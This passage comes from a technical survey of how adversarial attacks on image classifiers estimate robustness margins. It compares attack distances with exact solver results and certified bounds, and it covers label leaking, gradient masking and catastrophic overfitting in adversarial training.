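Many of these attacks remain in use. The 2026 pool of Scionis and colleagues contains DDN, FMN, APGDmin, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA and sigma-zero. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Neither includes L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack or Brendel and Bethge's, although newer attacks still use the logit gap and the linear estimate of distance.

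### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a distance

A fixed-budget attack only shows whether it found an adversarial example within ε, but an evaluator can run it at several values of ε. Cinà and colleagues start from a small or moderate ε, doubling it after a failure and halving it after a success until they have one value that fails and one that succeeds. They then bisect the interval between the two, testing the midpoint and keeping the half that still has a failure at one end and a success at the other.

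Suppose an attack succeeds at l-infinity sizes of 5/255 and above. Doubling the size from 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. Bisection then tests 6, 5, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.9375. After these ten runs, the interval is only 1/16 of a pixel level wide. However, each run gets only a tenth of the total queries, so 2,000 queries allow about 100 steps per run instead of 1,000.

Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one size also succeeds at every larger size. This holds for a perfect search, since a larger ball contains every smaller one. But a real attack takes different steps in different balls, and may fail at 6/255 but succeed at 5/255. Bisection would then wrongly discard everything below 6/255. The result would still be an upper bound, but larger than necessary. Evaluators should record the actual length of the perturbation, which may be shorter than the allowed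 ε.

Siedel and colleagues use a simpler method. They run PGD with very small steps and stop at the first label change. With large steps, their l-infinity distances clustered at a few values, because the attack could only stop after a whole step. Smaller steps gave smaller distances but took longer. They chose a step of 0.0003, about a thirteenth of one pixel level. For an adversarially trained network, they had to raise the limit from 500 steps to 10,000.

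The other conversion works on any adversarial example x′, regardless of how an attack found it. The evaluator runs a binary search along the straight segment from x to x′. If the classifier labels the midpoint differently from x, the midpoint becomes the new far end. Otherwise, it becomes the new near end. Ten halvings locate a boundary crossing to within about a thousandth of the segment's length, using ten forward passes and no gradients.

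In the two-input example, the point (1, 1) is adversarial at a distance of 1.41. The segment to the origin crosses the boundary at about (0.62, 0.62), so the search cuts the distance to 0.874, less than 1% above the margin. FAB finishes with a faster version of this search that takes only three steps. It estimates the crossing point by assuming that the difference between the two classes' logits changes linearly along the segment. This assumption is often reasonable, since Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit was mostly linear between an input and its adversarial example.

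The segment from x to x′ may cross the boundary more than once, and binary search can miss the nearest crossing. Suppose x′ is 2.0 away and the label differs from the original between 0.6 and 0.8, and again from 1.4 onwards. The search tests 1.0 first, finds the original label, discards everything closer and converges to 1.4. This is still a valid upper estimate of the margin, because the far end of the search always has a different label, but there is a closer adversarial example at 0.6. Testing points at intervals of 0.1 before the binary search would find it, but could still miss a narrower stretch. The distance to the first crossing equals the margin only if the nearest adversarial example lies in that direction.

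### What changes the reported distance

Running an attack for more steps usually helps it find a closer adversarial example, up to a point. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser came within 95% of its optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and they ran it for 10,000 to be safe. Some implementations return the last point of a run even if an earlier one was closer, so Cinà and colleagues record the closest one themselves. Extending a run then can't increase the distance. Starting a new, longer run still can, because many attacks shrink the step size on a schedule set by the planned number of steps, so a run planned for 1,000 steps follows a different path from one planned for 500.

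Restarts help when the first path leads to the wrong part of the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball around the original input, with a radius equal to the smallest adversarial distance found so far. FAB starts from points at half that distance from the input. Croce and Hein compared FAB with 10 and 100 restarts over six networks and five perturbation sizes for each norm. The extra restarts lowered average robust accuracy by less than one percentage point for l2 and l-infinity but by 3.8 points for l1.

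An untargeted attack moves towards whichever class appears closest from its current position, which can lead it away from the class that is actually closest. If one class appears to be 1.0 away but is really 1.5 away, and another appears to be 1.2 away but is really 1.1 away, the attack may move towards the first even though the second is closer. Carlini and Wagner attack every wrong class in turn and keep the closest result. Scionis and colleagues add targeted runs against the nine most likely wrong classes and count any wrong label reached on the way. Those nine are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

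The choice of loss can matter even more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With the easiest target class, the mean l2 distance was 1.94 for the logit gap and 2.46 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A loss based on how far the target's probability fell short of one half gave 5.01 and succeeded on only 86% of images. Probabilities are nearly flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary, so a constant c large enough to start the search is far too large once the search nears the boundary.

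Cross-entropy can also stop PGD. With two classes, its gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^gap), where gap is the logit gap. For a gap of 10, this factor is about 0.00005. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the gap to 1,000, and a computer then rounds the factor to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. This scaling increases the excess without changing the labels or margins.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. The defence's robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy at an l-infinity perturbation size of 8/255. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% on the original network without any adjustment. It divides the logit gap by the size of that gap's gradient, so any common factor cancels. The difference of logits ratio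 (DLR), one of the two losses Scionis and colleagues use with APGDmin, also cancels common factors, because it divides the logit gap by another difference between logits.

### Why attacks fail on different inputs

One attack may fail on an input that another handles easily, because the attacks rely on different information. A flat loss around the input can stop PGD without affecting an attack that starts beyond the boundary and moves back towards the input. DeepFool's linear steps approximate a strongly curved boundary poorly, while a penalty method can follow the curve if its constant is suitable. If the boundary has several separate pieces, the starting point may determine which piece an attack finds.

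Siedel and colleagues compared attacks on the same 20 images. In the l-infinity norm, their version of PGD gave the smallest distances on average, but HopSkipJump, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, found closer examples for some images. In l2, Carlini and Wagner's attack tended to give the smallest distances but took about 40 times as long as PGD, and PGD still found closer examples for some images. They therefore ran two attacks on every image and kept the smaller distance. In Croce and Hein's l-infinity tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB was the best attack on average, but in one case robust accuracy was 17 percentage points higher under FAB than under the best attack.

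Adversarial training can produce failures of this kind. Croce and Hein found that PGD had trouble finding l1 and l2 adversarial examples that existed for an MNIST network trained with l-infinity adversarial training. FAB did far better, which they attribute to the attack using the gradient's direction but not its size.

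## Checks of estimated distances against exact and guaranteed values

On a small enough network, a solver can compute the exact margin, and subtracting it from an attack's distance gives the excess. On larger networks, evaluators can sometimes prove a lower bound on the margin, which limits how large the excess can be.

### Computing the exact margin

A ReLU network combines weighted sums, which are linear, with ReLUs, which are linear on either side of zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, a tool that uses this structure to turn the search for the nearest adversarial example into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

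Let z be a ReLU's input and y its output, and suppose z must lie between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. The program gives the ReLU a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The four constraints together reproduce the ReLU exactly. Another constraint requires the label to change, and the solver minimises the size of the perturbation. For the l-infinity norm, it minimises a number ε, subject to no input changing by more than ε.

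For example, suppose a classifier takes its label from the sign of

2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (0, 0) the output is 2. With both switches on, the output is 2 − 2x₁, which reaches zero at x₁ = 1. With only one on, the nearest zero is at (1, 1) or (1, −1). With both off, the output stays at 2. The l-infinity margin is therefore 1.

Thirty switches would give about a billion cases, so the solver avoids trying them all. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem quick to solve. This relaxed problem allows every solution of the original and some others, so its minimum can't be above the margin. The solver then creates two branches by fixing one switch at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, solves the relaxed problem in each, and repeats this with other switches. It drops any branch whose minimum is no smaller than the distance to the closest adversarial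 example found so far. When no branches remain, that distance is the margin, up to a small numerical tolerance. If time runs out first, the solver still has lower and upper bounds on the margin.

MIPVerify is fast mainly because it needs few switches. A ReLU needs no switch if its input can't change sign within the search region. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of about 121 had inputs that could change sign when each pixel moved by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image took 3.5 seconds. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture had about 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

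The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network had been trained to be easy to certify, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. These figures date from the late 2010s and don't show what verifiers can handle in 2026.

### Checks of single attacks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues checked Carlini and Wagner's attack with an older exact solver, Reluplex, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used a network with about 20,000 weights and a second version trained with PGD. For ten MNIST images, they ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 tasks per network. Reluplex decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so they ran it repeatedly in a binary search to find the smallest distance to within 0.001.

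In the l-infinity norm, Reluplex finished 35 of the tasks on both networks:

| Network | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean exact distance | Mean excess per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| PGD training | 0.180 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

PGD training made the exact distance about 4.2 times as large on average, but reduced it in 7 of the 35 tasks. Carlini and Wagner's attack overestimated the exact distance by about the same proportion for both networks, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of overfitting to the training attack. Their result proves that the gain was real on these tasks. It does not prove that PGD, the training attack, would have measured the gain fairly, because they did not use PGD to measure the distances.

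The 35 tasks also tend to have short distances. On the standard network, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 tasks. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 on those 38 and 0.063 on all 90.

Some individual errors were much larger than 12%. For a handwritten 9 on the PGD-trained network, the exact adversarial examples were 21% to 47% closer to the original image than the attack's. For most target labels, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example. Random starting steps helped little, but after a small step in the right direction, the attack converged to the nearest example.

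Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD by comparing the robust accuracy it gave with the exact value. The table shows the MNIST networks for which their solver gave a definite answer on every test image. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the loss and does not need an attack.

| Training | Perturbation size | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
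| PGD | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

At 0.1, PGD was further off for the network trained with PGD than for the certified network, but the two networks also had different architectures. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the certified one would make a fairer comparison. The solver didn't reach a result for every image on that network, so PGD's overestimate could be anywhere from 0.11 to 3.11 points.

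The bottom row is more surprising because PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points for a network that had not trained on PGD examples. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed more adversarial examples as the margin approached the perturbation size used in training. They attribute this to PGD starting from a random point in the allowed ball and succeeding only if the gradient leads from there to an adversarial example. When the ball barely crosses the decision boundary, few starting points lead to one. They point out that developers could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the tested size.

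### Seven search methods on eighteen networks

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger check and reported the results separately for each training method. They built three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 architectures, with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, and trained each in three ways: normally, with PGD, and with PGD plus pruning and a penalty that make exact solving easier. They attacked about 2,300 test images per dataset in the l-infinity norm with a pool of PGD, the nearly identical basic iterative method (BIM), FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, Brendel and Bethge's attack, and uniform random noise. They then computed the margins with MIPVerify. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

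With the strong settings, which favour close adversarial examples over speed, the pool's distances were on average 4.09% above the margin for MNIST and 2.21% above it for CIFAR-10. Faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, gave 4.65% and 2.04%.

The pool's distances also had a nearly linear relationship with the margins. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line relating the two for each network, and the average R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.992 for MNIST and 0.997 for CIFAR-10. This supports using the pool to rank images by their margins for one network, but gives weaker support for ranking networks, because each network has its own line. If an attack's distances were exactly 2% above every margin for one network and 9% above every margin for another, R² would be 1 for both.

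The excess did differ between training methods. These are the mean excesses with the strong settings:

| Architecture | Standard training | PGD training | PGD training with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

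For all six architectures, the excess was larger after PGD training than after standard training, and the faster settings gave the same pattern. The pool therefore slightly overstated the gain from PGD training. In the worst case, MNIST C, it exaggerated the ratio between the two networks' distances by about 4%. This error is negligible next to a fourfold gain like the one Carlini and colleagues measured, but it could reverse the ranking of two defences whose margins differ by 3%.

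These results do not settle whether PGD was the cause. PGD alone had a mean excess of 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10, far more than the pool, but the tables for single attacks average over the three training methods, so they don't show whether PGD did worse on the networks trained against it. Other researchers could check this with UG100, a dataset Marro and Lombardi released of the adversarial examples from both MIPVerify and the attacks.

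The training attack may not explain the whole difference. The pruned networks were also trained on PGD examples, yet on CIFAR-10 A and B they had a smaller excess than the standard networks. PGD missed many adversarial examples for Tjeng and colleagues' certified networks, so robust training of any kind may make attacks less accurate.

Removing PGD from the pool raised the mean excess only from 4.09% to 4.26% on MNIST and from 2.21% to 2.50% on CIFAR-10. This doesn't show how the pool would perform without the training attack, because BIM was still in it.

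Brendel and Bethge's attack was the most useful member of the MNIST pool. Without it, the pool's mean excess rose to 6.76%, even though its own mean excess was 18.5%, worse than PGD's. It came very close to the margin on many images and was far off on others, where other attacks in the pool did better. On CIFAR-10, its mean excess was 509% with the strong settings and 51% with the faster ones, which used fewer steps but made each step size setting 100 times larger. This probably explains why the faster pool did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

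The averages leave out images for which MIPVerify did not reach the exact optimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The attacks may also do worse on these images. The share of images the solver finished varied between networks. For CIFAR-10 B, it was 56% after standard training, 59% after PGD training and 82% with pruning. But missing images can't explain the whole pattern, because the solver finished every image for all three CIFAR-10 C networks and the excess was still larger after PGD training.

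The networks' small size is a bigger limitation. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly, and their PGD training used perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. None of them were designed to mislead attacks. The results show that a varied pool can come very close to the margin on small, ordinary networks, but its estimates could exceed the margin by much more on a large network with gradient masking.

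### Certified lower bounds

When computing the exact minimum distance takes too long, a certified lower bound can still put a limit on how much an attack overestimates it. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.1 and a proof shows that none exists within 1.0, the overestimate is at most 0.1, whatever attack the developers trained against.

Bound propagation computes such proofs by carrying limits through the network layer by layer. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which bounds each ReLU separately. In the two-ReLU example, if each input can change by up to ε from zero, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are each at most 2ε, so each ReLU outputs at most 2ε. The network's output is then at least 2 − 4ε, which proves that the label can't change within 0.5. This is only half the margin, because the two ReLUs can't both reach 2ε at the same time. The first would need x₂ = ε and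 the second x₂ = −ε.

Enclosing each ReLU between straight lines gives a tighter bound. The upper line is ε plus half the ReLU's input. Adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. The output is therefore at least 2 − 3ε, which raises the certified lower bound to 0.67.

Tjeng and colleagues found a similar loss on small MNIST networks, and it grew with depth. When the bound is less than half the margin, even a perfect attack returns a distance more than twice the bound, so it could appear to overestimate the margin by more than 100%.

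Certificates can also favour a training method. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the best earlier certificates gave a robust accuracy 1.4 percentage points below the exact value for a network with certified training and 5.7 points below it for a PGD-trained network. Comparing the networks by these certificates would therefore exaggerate the lead of the one with certified training by more than four points.

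Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks, but it certifies a smoothed version of the classifier instead of the original. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each and returns the most common label. If the network returns that label with probability p above ½ under noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed label can't change within an l2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is 0.64. Evaluators estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

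The original network could still have an adversarial example at 0.1, in a region so narrow that the noise rarely lands there. The smoothed classifier's certificate is therefore not a lower bound for the original network, and it can't be paired with an attack on that network. For this reason, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) warn against reading much into such a comparison in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They used both attacks and smoothing to test whether particular groups of images were more or less robust than the rest. When they checked the results against exact margins for logistic regression, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack were each right about 125 of 151 groups, and smoothing was right about 101.

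### CLEVER and the problem of estimated lower bounds

CLEVER estimates a lower bound without proving it or running an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* because they thought measuring robustness with attacks could bias the results, for example in favour of adversarially trained networks.

The method starts from a valid bound. Let g be the logit gap between the original label and another label at the input, and let L be the largest size of that gap's gradient anywhere within distance R. The gap can't shrink faster than L per unit of distance, so the other label can't take over within

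min(g / L, R).

When there are several other labels, the bound is the smallest of these values. The gradient's size is measured in the dual norm, as in the formula for linear classifiers.

The earlier classifier, which takes its label from the sign of x₁² + x₂ − 1, has an output of size 1 at the input (0, 0). The length of its gradient is √(4x₁² + 1). Within a radius of R = 1 around the input, the largest gradient is √5, or about 2.24, so the lower bound on the margin is 1/2.24 = 0.45. Choosing R = 0.62 gives the best bound, 0.62. DeepFool's distance was 1.02, so the bound and the attack together place the l2 margin between 0.62 and 1.02, and its true value is 0.87.

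L is unknown for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from random points in the ball. It divides the points into batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima and uses that upper end as the estimate of L. If the estimate is too small, the supposed lower bound is too large. In the example with R = 1, an estimate of 1.8 would give a bound of 0.56 instead of 0.45, and an estimate of 1.0 would give a bound of 1.0, which is above the margin.

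*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a vulnerable network that first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely changes an ordinary 8-bit image, but it makes the network's output constant except where a pixel jumps between levels. Random samples almost never land exactly on a jump, so CLEVER finds only zero gradients and rates the network as extremely robust.

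CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The theory then applies, but the ramps can be made so narrow that the chance of sampling a point on one is as small as desired. Computer rounding can have a similar effect without any deliberate defence, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened, and Goodfellow pointed out that an estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold.

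CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they use logits, which avoids saturation, and that sampling many random points probably reaches beyond any small region of masked gradients. They accepted that layers without usable gradients, such as rounding, remained a concern. Their reply answers the objection for masking confined to the final output or to a small neighbourhood of the input. It doesn't answer the ramp example, where gradients are zero almost everywhere, and using logits doesn't stop sigmoid units inside the network from saturating.

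Siedel and colleagues later tried to bound the margin from above with two attacks and from below with CLEVER. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and three networks: a standard one, one trained with random noise and other random image changes, and an adversarially trained one. A CLEVER score can't be a lower bound if it is larger than the distance to an adversarial example. With the largest number of samples, CLEVER scores failed this check for about 15% of images on the standard network in both l2 and l-infinity, and for 14% on the adversarially trained network in l2. On the noise-trained network, they failed for about 18% in l2 and 54% in l-infinity. The true error rates may be higher, since a score can be above the margin but still below the distance found by the attacks.

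Taking fewer samples was much faster but less reliable. On the standard network in l2, the smallest sample setting took about 15 minutes and was wrong for at least 37% of images, while the largest took 18.5 hours. Many scores were also too low to be useful. The mean l1 score on the standard network was 0.18, compared with a mean adversarial distance of 3.66.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that CLEVER did badly on the noise-trained network because its random samples resembled the random changes used in training. In l-infinity, the mean CLEVER score was about three times as large for this network as for the standard one, while the mean adversarial distance was only about twice as large. Although CLEVER does not depend on an attack, it can still favour a network whose training resembles the test.

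## Experiments that train against one attack and test with another

For networks too large for an exact solver, researchers can look for bias towards the training attack by comparing attacks. They train several networks, each against a different attack, and test every network with every attack. The results form a grid with a row for each network and a column for each test attack, and the diagonal contains the results for each network against the attack used to train it.

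A network's margins are the same whichever attack measures them, so differences within a row come entirely from the attacks. If attack A reports a mean distance of 1.6 on a network and attack B reports 1.1, A's mean excess is at least 0.5. A large value on the diagonal proves nothing by itself, because successful training should also make the training attack work less well. A gap between two attacks proves little either, since one of them may be weaker on every network. What matters is how much the gap grows with training:

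[A − B on the network trained against A] − [A − B on an untrained network].

Here "untrained" means trained without adversarial examples. The margins cancel inside each bracket, leaving only differences in excess. If A and B both give 1.1 on the untrained network, the result is 0.5, so training against A raised A's excess by 0.5 more than B's. The grid can't show whether B's excess also rose.

### L-BFGS against linear programming

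Bastani and colleagues built a small grid for LeNet, an MNIST network, using L-BFGS and their own search based on linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Their search keeps each ReLU in the same state, on or off, as at the original image. With this pattern fixed, the network's outputs are linear functions of the input, so finding the nearest point with another label is a linear program. MIPVerify would also try the other combinations of on and off. Skipping them makes the search fast but means it can miss closer adversarial examples.

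The linear program can succeed or fail on the classifier with output 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), depending on the starting point. At (0.5, 0) both ReLUs are on, the output is 2 − 2x₁, and the program finds the exact l-infinity margin of 0.5. At (−0.5, 0) both are off and the output stays at 2 while they remain off, so the program finds no adversarial example, although the decision boundary is only 1.25 away, at (0.75, 1.25).

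Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned LeNet for two rounds on the adversarial examples from each attack. The table gives the share of test images for which each attack found an adversarial example within 20 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, so lower is better.

| Network | Tested with L-BFGS | Tested with linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
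| Fine-tuned on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the failures found by L-BFGS, but only 18 of the 715 found by linear programming. The network fine-tuned on linear-programming examples improved by 15% under L-BFGS and 30% under linear programming.

Under each attack, the network tuned with that attack also ranks as the most robust. Pooling the attacks, so that an image counts if either one succeeds, gives a single ranking. On the network tuned with L-BFGS, the pool succeeds on at least 6.97% of images, because linear programming alone does. On the network tuned with linear programming, it succeeds on at most 5.03% + 1.12% = 6.15%, even if the two attacks never succeed on the same image. The network tuned with linear programming therefore ranks as more robust. The pooled ranking could still be biased towards that network, because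 the stronger attack in the pool is the one used to tune it.

The two fine-tuned networks differed both in the attack used to generate their training examples and in how far the wrong label had to lead in those examples. Bastani and colleagues required a lead because rounding to whole pixel levels can undo an adversarial example. They set it at 3.0 for linear programming but only 0.15 for L-BFGS, which found far fewer examples when the required lead was larger. The L-BFGS examples may simply have been worse for training.

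For CIFAR-10, they tested only some combinations of training and test attacks. Fine-tuning a larger network on linear-programming examples reduced its failures from 61.5% to 59.6%, but they measured this only with linear programming, and their MNIST results give reason to avoid testing with the training attack alone.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

One-step training attacks have produced much larger gaps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. Their training attack took one gradient step towards the class that the network considered least likely. They then tested the network with the same step and with an attack that repeats it in small increments, both at an l-infinity size of 16 on the 0–255 scale:

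| Training | Accuracy without attack | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

The one-step attack suggests that the network has become almost immune. The repeated steps show almost no improvement.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, accuracy rose from 76.6% on unaltered images to 88.7% on images perturbed by up to 8 levels. A competent attack should not raise accuracy, because it can always leave the image unchanged. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the step, which they call label leaking. A label has leaked if the network classifies the perturbed image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

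Label leaking can distort a comparison of training methods. Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM to test networks they had trained with several one-step attacks. At size 8, the network trained with FGSM scored highest, at 85.3%, while the one trained with steps towards the least likely class scored 76.2%. They discounted the FGSM result as artificially high and recommended the least-likely-class attack, or a similar one with a random target class. Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took many steps.

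Higher accuracy on perturbed inputs than on unperturbed ones is an obvious warning of label leaking, but labels can leak without it. In an older MNIST network, 79 of 10,000 labels leaked at one perturbation size. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

Label leaking can't explain the 73.9% in the table, because the least-likely-class attack never uses the true label. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attributed the result to gradient masking. The network had reached a low training loss by distorting the loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step produced a harmless perturbation, without becoming robust throughout the ball.

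They tested this by adding a random step before the gradient step. The random step used half the allowed perturbation and the gradient step used the rest. These are the error rates at a size of 16/256, compared with 22.0% for both networks on unaltered images:

| Test attack | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
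| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, starting in a random direction worked better than starting along the gradient, so the gradients near the image were misleading. A check for vanishing gradients would have missed this problem, because the gradients' average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard network.

Adversarial examples computed on other networks gave another sign of masking. A one-step attack computed on Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate on the adversarially trained network, but the same attack computed on the network itself caused only 26.6%, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against Inception v4 than examples computed on the standard network. Training had therefore made the attack produce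 weaker examples, as well as making the network better at handling them.

Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, to separate the attack from the network being trained. Whether this ensemble method looked better than ordinary one-step training depended on the test. The ordinary method had an error rate of 26.6% against its own one-step attack, compared with 43.3% for one of the ensemble-trained networks. Against the worst of 20 attacks transferred from other networks, the ensemble-trained network did better, with 33.4% errors compared with 40.8%. Neither result is strong evidence about the margins, since both networks had similarly high error rates when the attack used the random step or many gradient steps.

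Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way was more than 90% accurate against that attack but only 18% accurate against 20-step PGD. A learned generator, like the one Tibo and colleagues trained alongside their classifier, could in principle cause the same kind of masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also work well for many epochs, or passes through the training data, and then fail suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their ordinary FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave a network with 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under PGD at 8/255. When each FGSM step began from a random point in the ball and had a length of 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 46%, not far below the 51% from PGD training. With a step length of 16/255, it was again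 0%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one FGSM-trained network through the collapse, which happened around epoch 23:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the training attack was a reasonable measure of this network's robustness. Within an epoch, it became useless for that purpose.

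Gradient alignment helps explain why. It is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the surrounding ball, averaged over images. If the gradient is constant throughout the ball, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, as it does for a linear classifier. At an alignment of 0.05, the gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the rest of the ball.

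Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so small random changes to the image switched many of its ReLUs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so this explanation is better supported for the small network.

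Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagreed with Wong and colleagues, who thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Ordinary FGSM moves each value by the full 8/255 up or down, and a network may learn to resist only those exact changes. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD and forced every value to one of those two extremes, robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. They argue that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start. The random start only postponed the collapse to larger perturbations, since robust accuracy still fell to 0% when training at 10/255.

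The location of the missed adversarial examples affects the distance estimate. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes it found tended to be further inside the ball than on a healthy network. For example, a network might classify an image correctly when FGSM moves the pixels by 8 levels but incorrectly when they move by 4. A single full-size FGSM step misses these examples, and binary search back towards the image can't recover them because it has to start from an adversarial example.

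The problem also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse after training with a one-step version of DeepFool. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also observed it with two-step PGD at larger perturbation sizes.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in finer detail by saving a network every 25 batches (a batch is the small group of images used for one update). Accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed within 75 batches. In a run saved every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved gradually from a running average of the network's weights to the collapsed weights. Along the way, robustness fell by 69% to 77% but the training loss stayed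 within 7.5% of its usual level, so a developer watching the loss would have little warning.

Pan also found that accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse. An attack similar to the training attack can therefore fail along with it, so replacing FGSM with a short PGD run would not have made the test fair. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a warning sign before the collapse, when a few of the training attack's perturbations already lower the loss they are supposed to raise.

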